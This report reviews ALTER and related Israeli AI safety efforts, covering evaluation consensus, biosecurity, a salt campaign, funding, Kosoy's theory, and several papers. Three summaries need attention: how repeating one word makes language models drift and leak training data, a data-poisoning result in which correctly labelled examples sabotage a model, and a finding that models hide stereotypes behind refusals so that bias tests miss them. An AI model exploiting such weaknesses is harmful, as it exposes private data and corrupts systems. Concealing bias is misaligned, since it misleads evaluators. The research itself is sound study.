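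The project uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or change one's mind. The organisers registered their procedure in advance and invited people from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Registration makes it harder to change the rules once the answers are in, but the result still depends on who takes part, and experts can agree on a wrong answer.

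By June the project had published its first guidance and a public statement signed by individuals and organisations around the world. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations and for reporting their results. That summer ALTER said the Delphi process was complete and the team was writing the results paper. That paper should show how strongly the experts agreed and where they disagreed, which matters more for judging the guidance than the number of signatures.

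Such a project might be useful because, as Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe, AI companies help design the evaluations of their own products, and policymakers then treat these evaluations as if they came from the kind of deliberation that produces a standard. Evals-Consensus adds some of that deliberation. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that a network of government AI institutes has also been working out areas of agreement. Governments are better placed to put their conclusions into practice.

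### The US consortium and biosecurity

In the first half of 2024 ALTER joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the US standards agency NIST set up to bring companies and researchers together. ALTER worked there mainly on whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons. It hoped to inform AI companies and encourage them to test their models, and didn't expect NIST to impose standards. The change of US president slowed the work in 2025. Members can share most of the work only with each other, so outsiders can't easily judge ALTER's contribution.

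Under ALTER's contract with RAND, a US research organisation, Manheim wrote a public report on how AI might be used to design pathogens. He presented it in December 2025 at a side event during a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The contract had ended by summer 2026. Israel has not joined the convention, and ALTER has discussed the obstacles to joining with people at the treaty's meetings. ALTER has also started working on possible changes to Israel's regulations with the country's oversight board for dangerous biological research, but much of this work is on hold because of the war.

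### Salt iodisation

ALTER's campaign to add iodine to Israeli table salt is the best test of its domestic influence, because the goal is clear and the process is public. Iodine deficiency during pregnancy can harm a child's brain development, and iodised salt is a cheap way to prevent the deficiency. ALTER calls the measure "high-leverage", but in its updates from 2024 to 2026 it doesn't estimate how much harm the deficiency causes in Israel.

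The bill ALTER had worked on reached the Knesset on 23 December 2024 with several co-sponsors. By July 2025 the health and industry ministries had signalled support for iodising all table salt, and Manheim was due to speak at a Knesset meeting on the subject. In December 2025 ALTER reported that it had got the Health Ministry to commit to a regulation. The ministry had sent the text for regulatory review and was working on monitoring, the effect on prices and how to announce the regulation.

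The ministry was then optimistic about finishing soon. In summer 2026, about a year and a half after the bill, the regulation was still under review and had not gone out for public comment. ALTER called this a "nominal success" and blamed the political situation and the slow pace of regulatory change.

A commitment from a ministry is an achievement for such a small organisation, if ALTER's account of its part is right. But the ministry might have acted without ALTER, and no one benefits until the salt changes. ALTER had also hoped the campaign would introduce it to lawmakers it couldn't otherwise reach. The campaign may have done so, but AI legislation would be harder to pass than a health measure that two ministries already support.

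### Funding and the grantors' criticisms

ALTER could run the campaign partly because it had income from contracts. Grants often can't be used for lobbying, but ALTER could use money from RAND and from ARIA, the British research agency that funds Kosoy's now separate team, to pay a lobbyist. The contracts also kept ALTER going. ALTER said in mid-2024 that grants had not fully covered that year's core work, and that the RAND contract had greatly improved its position. By December it had little money in reserve, and contracts made up almost all of its expected income for 2025.

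That year the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given ALTER a small early grant but nothing in its main round, which had too many applicants. One grantor commented that Israel was not a priority country, and ALTER answered by pointing to its international policy work. A second wrote that generalist organisations with several priorities were harder to evaluate, which ALTER called "unfortunate" but didn't dispute. The second grantor had a point, because a funder would have to assess work on AI standards, pathogens and salt, and in each of these ALTER is one of many participants or depends on a government to act.

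In mid-2025 Open Philanthropy and two grantors from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's smaller programme dealt with the problem by funding ALTER for a year, on condition that it spent the money on AI policy. By December 2025 ALTER had funding for its basic work through most of 2026. In summer 2026 it expected to have enough until the end of 2028, mainly from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although some of the grants were not yet final. That would be ALTER's longest period of secure funding since the collapse of FTX, but the money wouldn't pay for the extra staff ALTER wants for international AI policy and biosecurity.

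## Alignment research in Israel

ALTER has supported Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda since it began. The agenda tries to ground alignment in mathematical theorems about agents that learn. Kosoy compares the aim to cryptography, where a proof can't guarantee that a system is secure in practice, since someone may still use their birthday as a password, but it shows which assumptions the security depends on, so people can check them. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy also argues that experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory it is hard to know whether their results will hold for larger systems or in new situations.

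### Regret and worst cases

The agenda's main measure of learning is regret, which is how much worse a learner does than the best available policy. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.6 on average and another pays 0.5. Over 1,000 plays, the best policy earns about 600, so a learner that spends 100 plays on the worse machine before settling on the better one has a regret of 10. Some regret is unavoidable, but if it grows more slowly than the number of plays, the average regret per play shrinks towards zero.

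Proofs of this kind often assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world correctly. A real AI system can't rely on this assumption, because the world is more complicated than any model the system could hold. The world also contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, the simulation never ends.

Kosoy's approach to this problem, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis leave parts of the environment unspecified. The agent considers a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one, and chooses the option with the best worst case. Suppose option A pays 0.5 for certain, while option B pays 1 with a probability known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.9, and otherwise pays nothing. B's lowest possible expected payoff is 0.3, so the agent picks A. An agent with a uniform prior, which treats every probability in the range as equally likely,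 values B at 0.6 and picks B.

Which agent is wiser depends on why the probability is unknown. If the probability is fixed, the agent could learn it by trying B a few hundred times, and never trying B would be a waste. But if another agent can change the probability in every round, a long run of good results with B guarantees nothing above 0.3.

The worst-case rule also changes the benchmark for regret to the best payoff the learner could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis, which is 0.5 per round in this example. If B would in fact have paid out 90% of the time, a learner that always picks A has no regret but still misses 0.4 per round. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) acknowledge in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that their benchmark is easier to meet than the one used in related work, the best hypothesis in hindsight.

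### What the agenda has proved

Usually the learner doesn't know each arm's range at the start and has to learn that too. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis at the Hebrew University, gave an algorithm for a large class of these problems and proved that its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, the regret is about 1,000 times a factor that depends on the problem. Alexander Appel and Kosoy then extended the theory to a wider range of decisions, including simple forms of reinforcement learning, and Appel presented the work at a learning theory conference in 2025. Neither result showed that a computer could run the algorithms in a reasonable time.

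In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak established this for one special case, in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and the reward is linear. Their learner keeps an estimate of the possible average outcomes for each arm, picks the arm with the best worst case under that estimate, and plays it repeatedly. If the observed average fits the estimate, the reward is roughly the predicted worst case or better. If not, the learner expands the estimate to include the observed average. Each expansion enlarges the estimate by at least a constant factor, so expansions can't happen often.

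The first version played each arm for a fixed number of rounds, and its regret grew with the total number of rounds to the power of two-thirds, or about 10,000 over a million rounds, ignoring other factors. The final version moves on as soon as the evidence against its estimate is strong enough, which reduces that figure to about 1,000, and no algorithm can do much better. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

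They also proved that small changes make the problem NP-hard, so it almost certainly has no efficient algorithm. One such change is to have the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle in any number of dimensions) instead of a ball. In most of the hard cases, even a learner that already knew the true hypothesis couldn't find the best arm efficiently. The efficient algorithm is therefore hard to extend, and more realistic problems will need some other structure to be manageable.

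### The gap between the theorems and a method

In these bandit problems, a bad choice affects only one round, and the learner can choose again. The real world has what Kosoy calls traps, mistakes that nobody can undo. Suppose that in one world action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one, while in another world the effects are reversed. If a learner doesn't know which world it is in, its first action may trap it in the bad state forever, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret in both worlds. This is a serious gap for alignment because the disasters that worry researchers most are irreversible.

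The theorems also assume that the learner knows which rewards outcomes bring, whereas an aligned AI would have to work out what people want. Kosoy has proposed a method for this called Physicalist Superimitation, in which the AI would learn its user's values and act on them, but describes it as hypothetical. Stuart Armstrong, who spoke at the 2022 conference, and Sören Mindermann have argued that nobody can infer values from behaviour alone. For example, a chess player who keeps losing may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Kosoy argues that values can be inferred from behaviour alone. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, any proof that an AI has learned someone's values will need extra assumptions about how people think.

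People often ask Kosoy what a particular subproblem has to do with alignment, and she answers that every basic question about agents matters. She argues that an AI lacking some aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity from unaligned AI, and that an AI with an aspect nobody understands is probably unaligned itself. This may be true, but it would justify almost any research on agents, so it doesn't help much in choosing which theorems to prove first. It also doesn't explain how the theory applies to the neural networks that companies already use. Kosoy hopes that a theory of how learners exploit the world's modular structure will explain why deep learning generalises, which would help connect her work to those networks.

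In 2023 Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that the solution would come in time, and wrote that most of the work was still to be done. Kosoy and Pathak call their 2026 result "a small step". AI models may speed up the mathematics, as they did for that result, but they also speed up AI development.

### From ALTER to CORAL

Kosoy wanted to speed up the research by recruiting more people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued that adding researchers to the same alignment programme doesn't help much. Kosoy replied that the agenda had many problems people could work on in parallel.

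Hiring has been difficult, though. In mid-2023 ALTER wrote that its first hire for the agenda was "not as successful as hoped". Kosoy planned to give later recruits more guidance and to hire them only once they had concrete plans. Money from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes, replaced the lost FTX funding. A separate project in the United States took over that money and hired Gergely Szucs. ALTER's Lightspeed grant was for the same kind of mathematics. At the end of 2023 ALTER had a list of well over 100 people interested in mathematical alignment. According to ALTER, Szucs had left by mid-2025 to do something unrelated.

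By then Kosoy's team had become a separate organisation, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a request for money to hire a third researcher, describes a team of two, Kosoy and Appel, that had spent about $400,000 in a year, nearly twice EA Israel's current annual budget. That money came from the British agency ARIA, the donor lottery and three other funders. The request raised nothing, but CORAL seems to have grown anyway, since Vinayak Pathak listed it as an affiliation in October 2026.

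In summer 2026 ALTER reported that CORAL had funding until about the end of 2027, from British government sources and Coefficient Giving. ALTER still pays Kosoy's salary with that money and helps with administration. CORAL lists a Delaware address, but Kosoy also has a post in the Technion's mathematics faculty, so the agenda's link to Israel depends largely on Kosoy.

### Mentaleap and the repeated word

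Mentaleap works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. According to EA Israel, its members hoped this work would help reduce AI risk. *Sustaining and Scaling a Grassroots Research Collective for Neural Network Interpretability*, by the group's founder, Itay Yona, reports that it grew in three years from a small reading group to over 500 members and held more than 40 reading sessions. Yona doesn't define membership, and probably only a small share of the 500 do research. One member, Bary Levy, wrote that the group had helped Levy move into AI safety and had led to several collaborations and job opportunities.

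The group's best-known paper, *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), explains why language models often fail when asked to repeat one word many times. After a while they drift into unrelated text, and in earlier research ChatGPT had revealed parts of its training data this way. The paper traces the failure to a mechanism that normally helps models write fluently, in which they attend unusually strongly to the first token (a word or part of a word) in a text. An early layer marks that token, and one or two neurons in a later layer amplify the signal.

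In Meta's model LLaMA-2, the early layer identifies the first token indirectly. Each token mostly attends to tokens unlike itself, but the first has nothing before it and can only attend to itself, which marks it as first. In a long run of one word, each copy attends almost only to other copies, so the layer marks them as first too. The later neurons amplify all of them, and the output goes wrong. About 450 repetitions triggered this in LLaMA-1, and about 4,000 in LLaMA-3.

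Yona and colleagues fixed the problem by holding the responsible neuron at its normal value for every token after the first. On five standard tests of three models, no score fell by more than two percentage points, although Mistral's model did slightly worse on all five. Because they understood the cause, they could make a much more precise repair than filtering out repetitive requests. But the fix doesn't remove the underlying weakness, and the researchers couldn't explain why the failure leads models to reveal training data. They also worked with fairly small models.

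Yona and colleagues presented the paper at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The paper lists affiliations with Google DeepMind, Oxford and Berkeley but doesn't mention Mentaleap. It is good evidence that Mentaleap has capable members, but weaker evidence that the work depended on the group. Yona also lists two papers by other members, one a preprint and the other under review at the time.

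A $40,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund supported Mentaleap for about 18 months and paid for ten people to travel to conferences. Yona asked for more before the money ran out, apparently in August 2025, to pay for a part-time coordinator, computing power and meetings. It isn't publicly clear whether anyone funded the request. Mentaleap outlasted the grant, and Yona was still representing it that December.

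### Rachum and the chickens

Ram Rachum, who became ALTER's first AI safety fellow after the 2022 conference, borrows ideas about cooperation from animal societies. With funding from ALTER, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues trained groups of simple agents to play the game of Chicken in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). In each round, two agents each choose whether to be aggressive or give way, knowing only who their opponent is.

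All 300 groups developed a pecking order, in which some agents were consistently more aggressive and others yielded to them. Most groups developed their own order, so the rules of the game didn't determine which agents ranked highest. When the researchers moved some trained agents into a group of beginners, the beginners learned the same order.

The paper suggests that people may find it easier to understand and correct groups of AI agents that organise themselves in this way, but Rachum and colleagues haven't tested this. A pecking order can reduce conflict between AI systems without making them better for humans. Better teamwork could also just make AI more capable. ALTER admitted in 2023 that it struggled to tell whether machine learning research would help safety more than capabilities, and that it relied on informal advice from researchers elsewhere.

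The fellowship seems to have helped Rachum stay in the field. Rachum has since become a research intern at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in California and an affiliate of a lab at Tufts University, and has written with Manheim a series on alignment.

### The safety prize and university research

In 2025 ALTER and the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence (IAAI) created the Israeli AI Safety Research Prize, which ALTER funds. ALTER's earlier prize was only for work on Kosoy's agenda, but the new one is open to AI safety research more generally. Nominations for the second round close on 30 December 2026. IAAI names the committee for its doctoral thesis award every year but hasn't named the judges of the safety prize, so it is hard to know what they were looking for.

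The first prize went to Yonatan Slutzky, Yotam Alexander, Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen, of Tel Aviv University and Princeton, for a theorem about state space models. These models read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary, so they need less computation than the transformers in most language models. A large model can fit its training examples in many ways, some of which fail on new data, but training tends to find one that also works on new data.

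Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* that a single extra example can destroy this tendency, even if its label is correct. In their proof, a small "teacher" model labels the data and a larger "student" learns from it. When trained on one suitable example, the student matches the teacher even on longer sequences. When the extra example is added, the student fits both perfectly but makes errors on longer sequences.

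The student starts with many adjustable numbers close to zero. Normally one of them grows until it accounts for the data and the others hardly move, which gives a simple solution like the teacher's. The extra example changes all of them from the start, so training no longer finds the simple solution.

A saboteur could damage a model with data that passes every check for wrong labels. In three artificial settings, adding such data increased the error more than thirtyfold. Slutzky and colleagues also added 2,500 correctly labelled but subtly altered pictures to an image classifier's 45,000 training pictures, and its accuracy on ten targeted test pictures fell from 80% to zero. The theorem covers a narrow case and may apply only to a small set of starting points, so it proves that the danger exists but doesn't show how common it is.

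One honourable mention went to "Silenced Biases", by Rom Himelstein, Amit LeVi and three colleagues. Bias tests often use multiple-choice questions about social groups and score "can't tell" as a fair answer. The paper's main finding, according to Technion's *Congratulations to Rom Himelstein and Amit Levi* (2026), is that many models look fair because they decline to answer, while stereotypes remain in their internal representations. Common tests may therefore greatly underestimate bias. A hidden stereotype may do little harm if the model never acts on it, but a test that counts refusals as fairness can't detect the bias that could appear if the model stops refusing. The other honourable mention was for a framework that assesses language models' awareness of information security.

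None of the three papers is mainly about losing control of AI or continues Kosoy's agenda. As far as is publicly known, none of their 13 authors came to the subject through EA Israel or ALTER. Slutzky and colleagues had released their paper by October 2024, so the prize can't have prompted it. So far the prize has mainly drawn attention to work that universities were doing anyway. That may be useful if it leads more Israeli researchers to see their work as part of AI safety.

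There is plenty of such work. IAAI's 2024 thesis award went to Shauli Ravfogel of Bar-Ilan University for research on interpreting and controlling language models, and its 2026 award went to Argaman Mordoch of Ben-Gurion University for research on learning safe models for planning. The 2026 runner-up, Nitay Alon, also co-wrote Rachum's paper on pecking orders, so the two groups overlap a little. Tamar Rott Shaham of the Weizmann Institute worked with colleagues at MIT on an AI system that investigates how other neural networks work, as the institute's *Getting into the "mind" of the machine* describes.

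Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion has found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb that depends on only a few neurons. His team can also remove sensitive information from a model by editing specific neurons. But in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (2025), Belinkov warns that current methods mostly deal with simple tasks and small models. Studying larger models takes computing power, which Israeli universities may struggle to get. Lior Rokach of Ben-Gurion University, who plans to stress AI safety as a member of a United Nations panel on AI, told JNS that Israel has exceptional people in the field but is "still a small country" in the competition for computing resources.
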